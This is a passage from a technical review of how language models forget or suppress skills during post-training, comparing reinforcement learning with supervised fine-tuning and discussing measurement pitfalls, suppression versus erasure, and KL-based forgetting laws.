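A model can forget even problems from its training set, which makes it harder to blame a loss on missing data. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, studied this in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that reads both images and text. They call a problem mastered if all of the model's sampled answers to it are correct. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with equal rewards, so until the model makes a mistake on a mastered problem in training, that problem is much like a skill missing from the training data.

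Qin and colleagues call the flow of problems into and out of the mastered set correct-set turnover. Retention is the share of problems mastered at one step that are still mastered at a later step. Suppose a model has mastered 200 problems, and 50 steps later it has mastered 220, including 160 of the original 200. Retention is 80%. The total has grown by 20, but 40 problems have dropped out and 60 have come in.

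In an ordinary GRPO run, accuracy on validation problems stopped rising after roughly 100 steps, but the number of problems the model had once solved and now got wrong kept rising until the plot ended at 200 steps. In another run, the model reviewed problems it had already mastered, and in 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%) it gave a mix of right and wrong answers.

Neither figure proves that the model forgot anything. A model that solves a problem 97% of the time will often get eight answers out of eight right and count as having mastered it. On the next eight attempts, it will make at least one mistake about 22% of the time, even if its ability hasn't changed. The count of problems once solved and now wrong has a similar flaw. A problem that the model solves half the time will sooner or later enter the "once solved" group, and then appear as a loss in half of the later checks. With enough such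 problems, the count rises for a while even if the model's ability stays the same.

Qin and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled comparison. Starting from one checkpoint, they returned the same mastered problems to training either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. When the delayed problems came back, retention was lower than for those reviewed immediately, and the gap grew with the delay. Random variation affects both groups equally, so it can't explain the trend. However, the gap combines two effects, since performance on the delayed problems had more time to drift and the others had already received some corrective training.

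Turnover in a subject the model trained on is a useful baseline for judging losses in untrained subjects. If a model loses 5% of its answers in an untrained subject and 4% in a trained one, the absence of training data explains at most a small part of the 5% loss. The QwQ-32B results allow a rough comparison of this kind, with 1.5% forgetting in mathematics, which its training covered heavily. The rates for science (2.2%) and liberal arts (3.1%) are only slightly higher, so there is little sign that being outside the focus of training reduced performance in them. The rates for general knowledge (13.2%) and culture (15.7%) are well above the baseline and need another explanation.

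### Problems with the measurements

#### Answer format

When Harmon and colleagues read individual answers, they found that many of the apparent losses came from correct answers that the grading program marked wrong because they didn't end with a letter. The Nemotron code models often put the answer inside Python code. Some code-reasoning models gave the number instead of the letter when the options were numbers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had 21.4% forgetting, followed the prompt poorly and sometimes produced random text in several languages.

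Measured forgetting also depends on the prompt. Models further pretrained on code appeared to forget a lot when given a plain question in chat format, but much less when the prompt included worked examples. Question format may also explain the study's highest forgetting figure, 28.8% for OpenMath2. Although this model was trained on mathematics, it lost 17.1% of its answers in the mathematics group and gained only 6.9%. It seems more likely that the model stopped handling multiple-choice questions properly than that mathematics training destroyed so much mathematical knowledge.

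#### Unanswered questions

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use the term "RLVR tax" for side effects including overconfidence, weaker instruction following and fewer admissions of ignorance. They say the tax is neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR. They mainly argue that many published gains are unreliable until researchers control for such effects and for flaws in testing.

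Their test of factual questions shows how a change in willingness to answer can look like a change in knowledge. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, and a version with reasoning training and reinforcement learning left 63. If unanswered questions counted as errors, the second model would gain points for any extra attempts that were right. On the questions both models attempted, accuracy was 17.4% before the added training and 17.1% after. For the 14-billion-parameter version, it fell from 12.5% to 10.0%. Accuracy on shared questions rose between DeepSeek's models, from 27.5% for DeepSeek-V3 to 34.6% for DeepSeek-R1, while the number of unanswered questions fell from 480 to 81.

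"RLVR tax" is a poor name for the Qwen results because most of the change came before the reward step, as with DROP in 2022. In the 32-billion-parameter model, SFT on reasoning examples cut the number of unanswered questions from 2,492 to 76, and reinforcement learning then cut it to 63.

#### Number of attempts

Scores also depend on how many answers the tester samples. A model that solves a problem on 30% of its attempts has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in eight. A model given eight attempts after training will therefore score far higher than the same model given one attempt before training, even if training has not changed its ability.

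Tu and colleagues retested several RLVR models under the same conditions, averaging scores over 32 attempts at each problem. Open-RS3-1.5B, which its developers had reported at 46.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam, scored 30.9%. STILL-3-1.5B scored 31.5% instead of its reported 39.3%. But DAPO-Qwen-32B scored 51.6%, slightly above its reported 50.0%, and a small Nvidia model scored 6.4 points higher than reported on one test and 8.7 points lower on another. Differences in prompts, dataset versions and scoring rules all contributed to the discrepancies.

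AIME has only 30 questions a year, so one question is worth 3.3 points. Tu and colleagues estimate that random seeds and sampling settings shift scores by 3 to 5 points in either direction. A fall of one or two points on such a test after training in another domain is weak evidence of a real decline unless the researchers have averaged over many attempts and, preferably, several training runs.

#### Contaminated benchmarks

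A model may have seen the test questions during pretraining. To check for this, Tu and colleagues showed models the first 80% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the correct final answer for 58.0% of the problems in MATH-500, an older benchmark, while a small Llama model did so for 2.8%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the correct answer for none of the problems in AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's release.

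Some of the contrast would exist without contamination, because the AIME problems are much harder and the Llama model is weaker at mathematics. Still, it is hard to see how a model could often answer a question whose ending it has never read. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the Qwen models had no consistent advantage over Llama at completing the missing text, which suggests they are not simply better at guessing how a question ends.

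Contamination makes both losses and gains hard to interpret. If later training on another task lowers a Qwen model's MATH-500 score, the model may have become worse at mathematics, or it may only have lost some memorized solutions. Testing the model before and after that training on new problems of similar difficulty could distinguish the two, because memorized solutions would not help with new problems.

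## Whether a missing skill is erased or only suppressed

A suppressed skill is one the model still has but no longer uses by default. Rewording the prompt, adding a few worked examples, making a small correction to the model's output scores, or briefly retraining the model brings it back. None of these restores an erased skill, which the model needs about as much training to relearn as a model that never had it would need to learn it.

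A benchmark score alone can't show whether a skill was erased or only suppressed, partly because the score depends on how the test collects the answer. *InstructReplay* (2026) reports that SmolLM3-3B, a small assistant model, fell from 71% to 9% on the instruction-following test IFEval after training on questions about recent biomedical articles. It also did much worse on mathematics, reasoning and code, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, barely changed. MMLU was scored by comparing the probabilities of the listed options, whereas the other tests required a written answer. This suggests that the model kept its knowledge and lost some of its habits of answering. IFEval and MMLU also test different abilities, so a cleaner comparison would score the same questions both ways.

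### Old abilities after fine-tuning

If a new prompt restores a skill, the model must still have it, because a prompt changes no parameters. Worked examples in the prompt are a partial exception, since they can teach a very simple task. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, credit Kotha and colleagues (2024) with showing that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. When no prompt works, researchers can retrain the model, but then they must determine whether it is recovering the skill or learning it from scratch.

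Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used invented facts to test whether a model still holds knowledge it seems to have lost. They trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 fictional people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Because the facts were invented, the answers in one half give no information about those in the other, so retraining could restore the habit of answering but couldn't supply missing facts. Nearly all the facts had survived, since accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100% when they retrained the model from step 150, and to 96% when they retrained it from the end of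 its training on the new people.

The experiment on refusals is harder to interpret. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that changed its identity cut its safety score from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99%. But refusing is a simple response, and ten examples might also teach it to a model that had never had safety training.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small models to count how often the letter "a" appears in a string, then fine-tuned them to count the letter "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, "b" always appeared exactly once more than "a", so a model could count the "a"s and add one. They call this kind of small addition a wrapper around the old ability. The fine-tuned models did badly when asked to count "a", but switching off 5 to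 15 neurons restored much of the old skill and damaged the new one. A simple classifier could also predict the number of "a"s from the model's internal activity. Both results were clearest with a low learning rate, and a higher one changed more of the underlying computation.

Jain and colleagues also retrained the models to count "a" and compared them with control models that had originally learned to count "b". Psychologists call the time saved in relearning "savings", which here can be defined as

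savings = 1 − (steps to relearn) / (steps for the control to learn).

The control needed about 4,500 steps. Models whose original training included many "b"s needed between 100 and 1,000, at least 78% fewer. Models whose training included few "b"s, and which therefore relied on the shortcut, needed about 3,000, only a third fewer. The control also needed a higher learning rate, so these percentages probably understate the difference.

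In a more realistic test, they fine-tuned story-writing models to avoid plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Before this retraining, one of these models and a control that had never seen twists both included twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model reached 56% and the control 31%. After 300 steps, they reached 69% and 44%. The fine-tuned model had clearly kept something of the skill, but the control also improved quickly, so without a control, new learning within 30 steps could easily be mistaken for recovery.

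Palit and colleagues explain how a network can stop giving the right answers about many old facts at once while still retaining those facts. A network converts a prompt into a list of numbers called a hidden state, from which the output layer calculates a score, or logit, for every token. Training on new facts can move the hidden states of all the old facts in the same direction, which raises the logits of the new answers on prompts about old facts too. Suppose that on one such prompt, the right answer "Paris" has a logit of 8, "Rome" has 5, and "Osaka", an answer common among the new facts, has 3. A shift that adds 7 to "Osaka" makes it the top answer, but "Paris" still leads "Rome", so subtracting the 7 restores the right answer. Training also makes slower changes that differ from fact to fact. If these put "Rome" ahead of "Paris", no single correction can repair all the damaged facts.

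To test whether forgotten facts are erased or only suppressed, Palit and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on facts about invented people. Its recall of old facts fell but recovered as it learned the new ones, even though no old fact appeared in the training data. Recall later declined slowly. When the new facts were about real products, recall of the old ones never recovered on its own. The researchers then removed the largest single component of the total change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the missing facts in both cases, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

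They think the old facts stayed hidden in the product run because the shift remained useful. A product's type is a clue to its maker, so a shared shift helps the model choose among the new answers. An invented person's name isn't a clue to their employer, so the model has to learn each fact separately. Because the normalized hidden state has a fixed length, a large shared part leaves less room for the part that identifies each fact, so training eventually reduces the shift. A skill can therefore stay suppressed for as long as whatever hides it helps the model learn the new data.

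All of these experiments used supervised training, mostly on small models or invented data. They don't test whether a reward that favors one style of answer on every prompt would cause the same kind of shared shift, though it plausibly could.

### A collapse that one correction reverses

In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) used preference optimization to train Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists of four answers to driving questions, ranked from best to worst. The loss rewarded the model for giving better answers a higher average log-probability per token. On new lists, the trained model ranked the best answer first 99.5% of the time, but when it had to write an answer, it almost always repeated the meaningless token "textt".

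The ranking loss depends only on differences between answers, so a change that affects all answers similarly barely alters it. In the four collapsed models that Li and colleagues checked, the shift lowered the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers by 15 to 65 nats per token, but changed the gap between them by at most 2.7 nats on average. The shift also raised the logit of "textt". If an ordinary word's logit is 20 higher than that of "textt" in the original model, and the shift adds 30 to "textt", then "textt" ends up 10 higher at that position. The same can happen at almost every other position.

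Li and colleagues measured the shift as the average difference between the hidden states of the trained and original models. They passed this difference through the output layer to get one list of logit corrections, which they could apply to every token the model wrote. Subtracting half of this list reduced the share of degenerate answers on 60 new prompts from 100% to 0%. Correcting only the logit of "textt" left 22% of answers degenerate because the model began repeating a rare Cyrillic token instead. The model had kept its ability to write ordinary text through the collapse, but even after correction it didn't use the answer format of the driving task, which it had never learned.

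The collapse occurred in 14 of the 17 base models tested, but it depends on the loss. The loss used in these tests widens the preferred answer's lead until it reaches about 42 nats per token. Standard DPO stops at about 0.3 and didn't cause a collapse even with three times as much training. SimPO, a method between the two, sometimes produced strings of unrelated words. Adding SimPO's shift to the original model did not reproduce this damage, so some of the damage from preference optimization involves more than a single removable shift.

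### Skills that prompts no longer reach

Suppression would matter less if users could always get a skill back by asking for it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this with everyday decisions that people from different cultures might make differently, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question has two reasonable answers, at opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions. They trained 12 separate copies of Llama-3.1, one toward each end of each dimension, and tested them on new questions.

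The tests measured the model's default choice, its steerability and its recognition. A question counted as steerable if the model chose the matching answer when the prompt described either view and told it to answer accordingly. It counted as recognized if the model could say which answer expressed each view. Dierking and colleagues then trained the finished models on recognition questions alone:

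| Share of new questions | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer matches the trained view | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable toward both views | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognized for both views | 76% | 11% | 94% |

After SFT, the models gave the trained answer whatever the prompt asked for. In most cases they also failed to recognize which answer expressed the other side, so a refusal to argue for that side doesn't fully explain their behavior.

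Reward optimization had similar effects. In the RLHF runs, steerability and recognition fell at every strength of the KL penalty, and fell faster when the penalty was weaker. GPT-4.1 mini showed the same pattern with DPO. Both measures stayed above 80% at β = 2 and dropped below 25% at β = 0.05.

These prompts contained written instructions, not examples. Dierking and colleagues cite Sorensen and colleagues for broader evidence that released instruction-tuned models are less steerable than their base models. In the test suite from that work, a model has to imitate a person after seeing a few of the person's answers. If training makes a model less responsive to instructions and examples, a failed prompt is poor evidence that a skill was erased, because the model may still have the skill but be less able to use the prompt.

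The loss was also much smaller when the models answered in their own words instead of choosing between options. Another language model rated how well each answer followed the requested view, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. For the view opposed to the training, the average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12. Models that almost never chose the option expressing that view could still argue for it in writing, so changing the format recovered part of the skill.

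The recovery after recognition training also seems to support suppression, especially because that training included no steering prompts. However, recognition ended well above its original 76%, so the training must have taught the models something new. The effect is larger in a second experiment with US political survey questions, where the original model recognized both sides' positions on only 13% of the questions and the one-sided models reached 64% after recognition training. The recognition and steering prompts also have similar wording, which makes transfer between them easy. A model can learn the link between a view and an answer from other examples, unlike Zheng and colleagues' invented facts, so these results can't show how much of the old skill survived.

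### Distilling from the earlier model

Developers usually keep checkpoints from before each training stage. An earlier checkpoint can act as the teacher in on-policy distillation, scoring every token the later model writes. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* applied this method to an assistant that had to combine new domain knowledge with instruction following. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that the teacher was the model from before fine-tuning, and that distillation restored the lost behavior while keeping the new knowledge.

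*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) used this method after reward optimization on a model for Indian languages. The test required a short answer taken from a passage. The model had an F1 score of 50.4 after training with verifiable rewards, but 20 steps of training on a judge's scores cut this to 17.7. Twenty steps of distillation from the earlier checkpoint raised it to 47.1, recovering 90% of the loss. The paper does not consider this recovery a restoration, and the answers remained longer than the earlier checkpoint's.

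*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which appears to describe the same project, reports that distillation recovered 81% of the loss across six benchmarks. The distillation prompts covered mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with no translation, code or questions about passages. The model still recovered 74–99% of its losses on answering questions about passages. This makes it more likely that judge training had changed general habits, such as answer length, and left the ability to find the answer intact. But training on mathematics could also have moved shared parameters back toward their earlier values, which might repair even a partly erased skill. Distillation also changed behavior that had not needed repair.

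The speed of these recoveries is, by itself, weak evidence that the skills were only suppressed. At each position, the teacher supplied probabilities for 64 possible next tokens, which is far more information than one score for a whole answer. Twenty steps of distillation might teach a skill that 20 steps of reinforcement learning could not. A better test would be to distill the same teacher into a similar model that never had the skill, and compare how quickly the two models learn it, as Jain and colleagues did.

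Slow or partial recovery doesn't prove erasure either, because the repair may undo only part of the suppression. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) used checkpoints from earlier in the same reinforcement learning run as teachers, because they could solve many tasks that the best final checkpoint failed. Distillation improved overall results in all five domains tested, but the model did not recover some of the lost tasks and got worse at others. Those failures could come from erased skills, a poor choice of teacher, or interference between tasks during the repair.

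## Whether reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning on a narrow set of answers can suppress or damage skills those answers don't require. In the second half of 2025, three groups reported that reinforcement learning on the same tasks did much less damage, but they disagreed about why. In 2026, other researchers found that reinforcement learning could also cause large losses of skill, and they questioned the proposed explanations.

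### Staying close to the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each on either mathematics problems, chemistry questions or calls to software tools. They trained some copies with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct result, 0 for a wrong one, and no KL penalty. They trained the others with SFT on the same prompts, using correct answers from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and from GPT-4o for chemistry. They then tested all the copies on six unrelated benchmarks: HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, MMLU, IFEval, the commonsense test WinoGrande and the programming test HumanEval.

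Forgetting depends on settings such as the learning rate, so a comparison of two single runs could favor either method. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills that each method could reach. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on old skills barely moved with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), most steeply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. Larger models didn't improve the trade-off for SFT on chemistry, which was the same at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

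Shenfeld and colleagues used a small image network to find out what predicts forgetting, because they needed far more training runs than would be practical with a language model. They first trained the network to recognize clothing and to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, odd or even. Many different policies are perfectly accurate on the digit task, since 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct answers for a picture of a 4. They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. With reinforcement learning, the network could learn any correct policy, while with SFT it had to copy an arbitrary one, such as labeling every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1.

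Over roughly 500 runs per method, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against the forward KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks, measured only on digit images. The forward KL averages over the original network's answers, while the reverse KL averages over the answers of the network being trained. A quadratic curve in the forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and one in the reverse KL explained 93%. No measure of change in the weights or internal activations explained more than 58%. For the language models, the fit with forward KL explained 71%.

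Shenfeld and colleagues call this an empirical forgetting law. It would let developers use the training prompts to estimate the damage to skills absent from the preference data, without testing those skills. But KL and forgetting might rise together only because both grow with the amount of training.

Shenfeld and colleagues therefore tested the law by changing which labels SFT copied. Suppose the original network, shown a 4, gives each even label a probability of 0.18 and the odd labels 0.10 in total. Raising each even label to 0.20 makes the policy perfectly accurate at a reverse KL of ln(0.20/0.18) ≈ 0.11. Always answering 0 is just as accurate, but its reverse KL is ln(1/0.18) ≈ 1.71. For every image, they calculated the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the original network's and trained on labels drawn from it. This "oracle" SFT preserved more accuracy on clothing than reinforcement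 learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network on both tasks. In the digit experiment, then, the damage came from the labels that SFT copied rather than from imitation itself.

Reinforcement learning tends to find a nearby solution because it starts from the model's own answers. For any policy q that is always correct, the distance from the starting policy p splits into two parts:

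KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p restricted to correct answers) − ln p(correct).

The second part is the same for every such q, so the closest q is the starting policy with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. A policy gradient step samples answers and reinforces the correct ones, which moves the policy toward a version of itself rescaled in the same way. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeated steps lead to the always-correct policy closest to the starting policy.

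Real training meets those conditions only loosely. The proof assumes that the set of policies the model can represent has a particular geometry, which Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge doesn't generally hold for neural networks. It also assumes that each step fits the rescaled distribution almost perfectly. Rescaling would keep the ratios between the correct answers' probabilities fixed, but a single small gradient step on the logits raises each correct answer's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the likelier answers gain probability relative to the others.

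### Which part of reinforcement learning matters

GRPO differs from SFT in several ways. It samples from the current policy, learns from wrong answers as well as right ones, weights each answer by its advantage, and often includes a KL penalty. Lai and colleagues (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, and they think this is because the advantage estimate restrains the updates.

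Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task: GRPO, SFT, a version of reinforcement learning that uses only the model's own correct answers, and SimPO, which here learned from fixed pairs of right and wrong answers. GRPO and the correct-answers-only version, which both sampled from the current policy, preserved old skills better than the other two, whether or not they used wrong answers.

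Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion on more models in *Retaining by Doing*, first posted in October 2025. They trained four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They tested each model on the other two tasks, on mathematics and on two safety datasets. The SFT answers came from Llama 3.3 70B. Each cell in the table shows the percentage-point gain on the trained task, followed by the average loss on the others. A negative loss is an improvement.

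| Model and method | Instruction following | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
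| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05. Removing it made little difference except for Llama models trained on instruction following.

This version of REINFORCE uses the raw reward instead of an advantage. It caused little forgetting, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence against Lai and colleagues' explanation. In some runs, this may be only because the model learned little. On Countdown, Llama gained 7.5 points with REINFORCE and 60.4 with GRPO. Llama's instruction-following runs are a fairer comparison because REINFORCE and GRPO produced nearly equal gains. In those runs, REINFORCE lost 7.7 points, GRPO 3.4 and SFT 27.8. The advantage estimate may therefore help a little, but most of the difference between GRPO and SFT remains without it.

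Conversation was another skill that none of the three training tasks covered. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 before training on Countdown, 42.0% after reinforcement learning and 0% after SFT. The zero suggests that the model had stopped writing ordinary replies, but the skill may have been suppressed rather than erased.

#### How fresh the answers must be

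Chen and colleagues also ran SFT on the starting model's own correct answers. After training on MMLU this way, the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 with GRPO. Its forward KL from the starting model was 39.3, compared with 4.1 with GRPO, so it had moved far from the distribution its training data came from. If the oracle result applied to text, the model should have forgotten very little, because its own correct answers are samples from the closest always-correct distribution. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that five samples per prompt represent a distribution over long texts very poorly, and two passes over them make those particular texts much too likely.

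Forgetting nearly disappeared when the model wrote a new set of answers at the start of each epoch (one pass through the prompts). In two Qwen models, this iterative SFT caused mild or no forgetting, and accuracy on the new task roughly matched or exceeded that from SFT on the larger model's answers. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. Developers may therefore get most of the protection against forgetting without generating new answers at every step.

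### A theory of old and new behavior

SFT minimizes the forward KL from a target distribution to the policy, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the reverse KL. At first sight, SFT should forget less, because forward KL heavily penalizes a policy for missing any part of the target, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on one part.

Chen and colleagues simulated forward and reverse KL with bell curves. When the policy was a single curve that had to move from old behavior to new, forward KL forgot less. By the time each method had learned the new behavior, overlap with the old had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. They then gave the policy two curves, one for each behavior, which they consider closer to a real language model. Overlap with the old behavior fell by 0.12 under forward KL, while reverse KL moved the new curve into place and left the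 old one largely intact.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned the simulation into theorems. Their policy puts a share b of its probability on old behavior and 1 − b on new. Suppose that the two never produce the same output and that the policy already models both correctly. If SFT sees only new data, its forward KL is

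−ln(1 − b).

At b = 0.75 this is 1.39, and it reaches zero only at b = 0. Training therefore removes all probability from the old behavior, even though the policy models that behavior perfectly. The minimum is still at b = 0 when the two behaviors overlap.

For reverse KL, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan use a target that gives the old behavior a share a. The best policy then has b = a. Training can still distort the old behavior, but only through outputs that could plausibly belong to either one. If the two behaviors are bell curves d standard deviations apart and a = 0.5, the chance of assigning an old output to the new behavior under the target is at most

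½ × e^(−d²/8).

This is about 7% at d = 4 and 0.02% at d = 8, and the force that shifts the old behavior shrinks with it.

The two results assume different targets. The SFT data contains no old behavior, while the reinforcement learning target explicitly includes it. If the SFT data had the same share of old behavior as the reinforcement learning target, forward KL would also preserve that share. If the reinforcement learning target contained only new behavior, reverse KL would also drive b to zero. The theory therefore explains how a method can retain behavior that its target includes, but not why a reward for a new task would produce a target that includes old behavior.

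A KL penalty partly explains why reinforcement learning forgets less, because the optimal policy under the penalty keeps some probability on every answer the reference model might give. But that holds only for the training prompts, and the runs without a penalty also forgot little. The simplified model also has no prompts, so old and new behavior compete for the same probability. In a language model, a mathematics answer and a translation usually respond to different prompts, so training on one can worsen the other only because they share parameters.

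### Forgetting over several tasks

In Chen and colleagues' simulation, reverse KL also began to damage the old behavior when the new behavior started far from its target. This suggests that reinforcement learning may cause more forgetting when a task is very unfamiliar.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that earlier studies used familiar tasks that a model can easily retain. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which read images and text, on five tasks in sequence, covering medical images, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts. They chose datasets from May to October 2025 that were less likely to have appeared in pretraining and on which the models started with low scores.

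The table gives average accuracy on the five tasks, measured for each task right after the model trained on it and again after the model had trained on all five. The last two columns give the average of 11 benchmark scores from outside the five-task sequence. GRPO had no KL penalty in these runs.

| Model size and method | Right after each task | After all five | Other benchmarks, before | Other benchmarks, after |
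|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, SFT | 57.5 | 35.3 | 50.1 | 35.0 |
| 2 billion, GRPO | 55.9 | 44.3 | 50.1 | 43.9 |
| 4 billion, SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 59.5 | 44.9 |
| 4 billion, GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 59.5 | 53.1 |
| 8 billion, SFT | 62.6 | 42.6 | 59.7 | 51.0 |
| 8 billion, GRPO | 66.1 | 56.6 | 59.7 | 55.0 |

The averages understate the forgetting because they include the fifth task, which no later task could interfere with. Over the first four tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model lost about 14 points with GRPO and 28 with SFT. These results support the claim that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, which held at every model size on both the trained tasks and the other benchmarks, but they refute the stronger claim that it hardly forgets at all.

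The losses on uncovered skills were uneven. With GRPO, the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 68.2 to 47.6 on RealWorldQA, a test about everyday photographs, but rose from 56.9 to 65.1 on the visual mathematics test MathVista. The reward subtracted half a point from answers shorter than 20 words, so a change in answer style may explain some of the losses.

#### Distance on the old prompts

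Luo and colleagues object to measuring KL on the new task, because forgetting happens on the old one. They derive a limit on forgetting from the KL on old-task prompts. Let D be the average forward KL per token between the old and new policies, measured along answers that the old policy writes. If answers have at most H tokens and rewards vary by at most B, the average reward on the old task changes by no more than

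B × √(H × D / 2).

The proof first bounds the change in reward by B times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of answers. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by the square root of half the KL. The KL of a whole answer is the sum of the KL at each token, or H × D.

With rewards between 0 and 1, answers of up to 200 tokens and D = 0.0001, accuracy can change by at most 10 percentage points. At D = 0.01 the limit is 100 points, which allows any change. The inequality therefore gives a meaningful guarantee only when the policy has barely changed on the old prompts. The forgetting law doesn't explain why KL on new prompts should be related to KL on old ones, and mathematically it need not be unless the prompts are similar or shared parameters move both.

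Luo and colleagues propose continual policy optimization (CPO) to reduce the old-task KL without storing old data. After each task, CPO marks the weights that changed most, then penalizes changes to them during later tasks. With CPO, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy averaged 69.7 when each task was tested right after training on it, and 67.3 when all tasks were tested at the end. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final average of 56.2, close to the 55.9 of the best ordinary reinforcement learning method. CPO also kept the measured KL on old prompts much lower, which fits the theory. An ordinary KL penalty on the new prompts did not consistently improve final accuracy.

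### How well the forgetting law holds up

Chen and colleagues checked the law on their two smallest models and found a correlation of 0.52 between KL on the new task and losses on other tasks. Most of that correlation seems to reflect the gap between GRPO and SFT. GRPO had the smallest KL and the smallest loss in all six combinations of model and task. Between the two kinds of SFT, however, the one with the larger KL had the smaller loss in four of the six. For example, when the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen was trained on MMLU, SFT on its own answers led to a KL of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points, while SFT on the larger model's answers led to a KL of 9.2 and a loss of 11.9 points.

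In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) found that the relationship between KL and forgetting sometimes reversed. They fine-tuned models on 5,000 invented news passages or 3,226 biomedical documents, then compared the KL on the training text with performance losses on IFEval and a mathematics test. For the news passages, the four correlations (two models, two tests) ranged from 0.22 to 0.54. For the biomedical documents, three of the four were negative, the lowest being −0.55.

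These figures are weak evidence against the law. Each correlation comes from six data points, so its magnitude would have to exceed about 0.81 to differ from zero at the 5% level, and none does. The study also didn't include reinforcement learning, so it lacked the comparison in which KL had separated the methods best. On the present evidence, a small KL on the new task is a fairly good sign that a model has forgotten little, but a large KL is a poor guide to how much it has forgotten.

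The size of the loss also depended on the skill. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the news passages lowered its score by 14.9 points on IFEval and 25.4 on mathematics, but only 1.4 on the reasoning test BBH. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the skills that had gained most from the developers' post-training tended to lose most in later fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in Qwen3-8B. They conclude that ordinary fine-tuning moves a model back toward its pretrained state.

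Their own method keeps the model close to its starting point without on-policy sampling. A frozen copy of the starting model predicts a sentence given the earlier part of a document, and the model being trained learns to match those predictions given only the sentence. On the news passages, this raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen's score on questions about the news from 15.5 to 44.2, while its IFEval score fell only from 80.7 to 77.7. SFT on the starting model's own rephrasings of the documents didn't reliably reduce forgetting, so training on text the starting model wrote doesn't guarantee staying close to it.

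### Learning rate and the choice of target

Comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning change both where the answers come from and what the model learns from them. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) uses distillation to separate these two factors. A small student model learned to match a larger teacher's token probabilities on medical, scientific and arithmetic tasks, using texts written by either the teacher or the current student, with everything else held fixed. The experiments tested each source of texts with both directions of KL and two learning rates, with three runs per combination.

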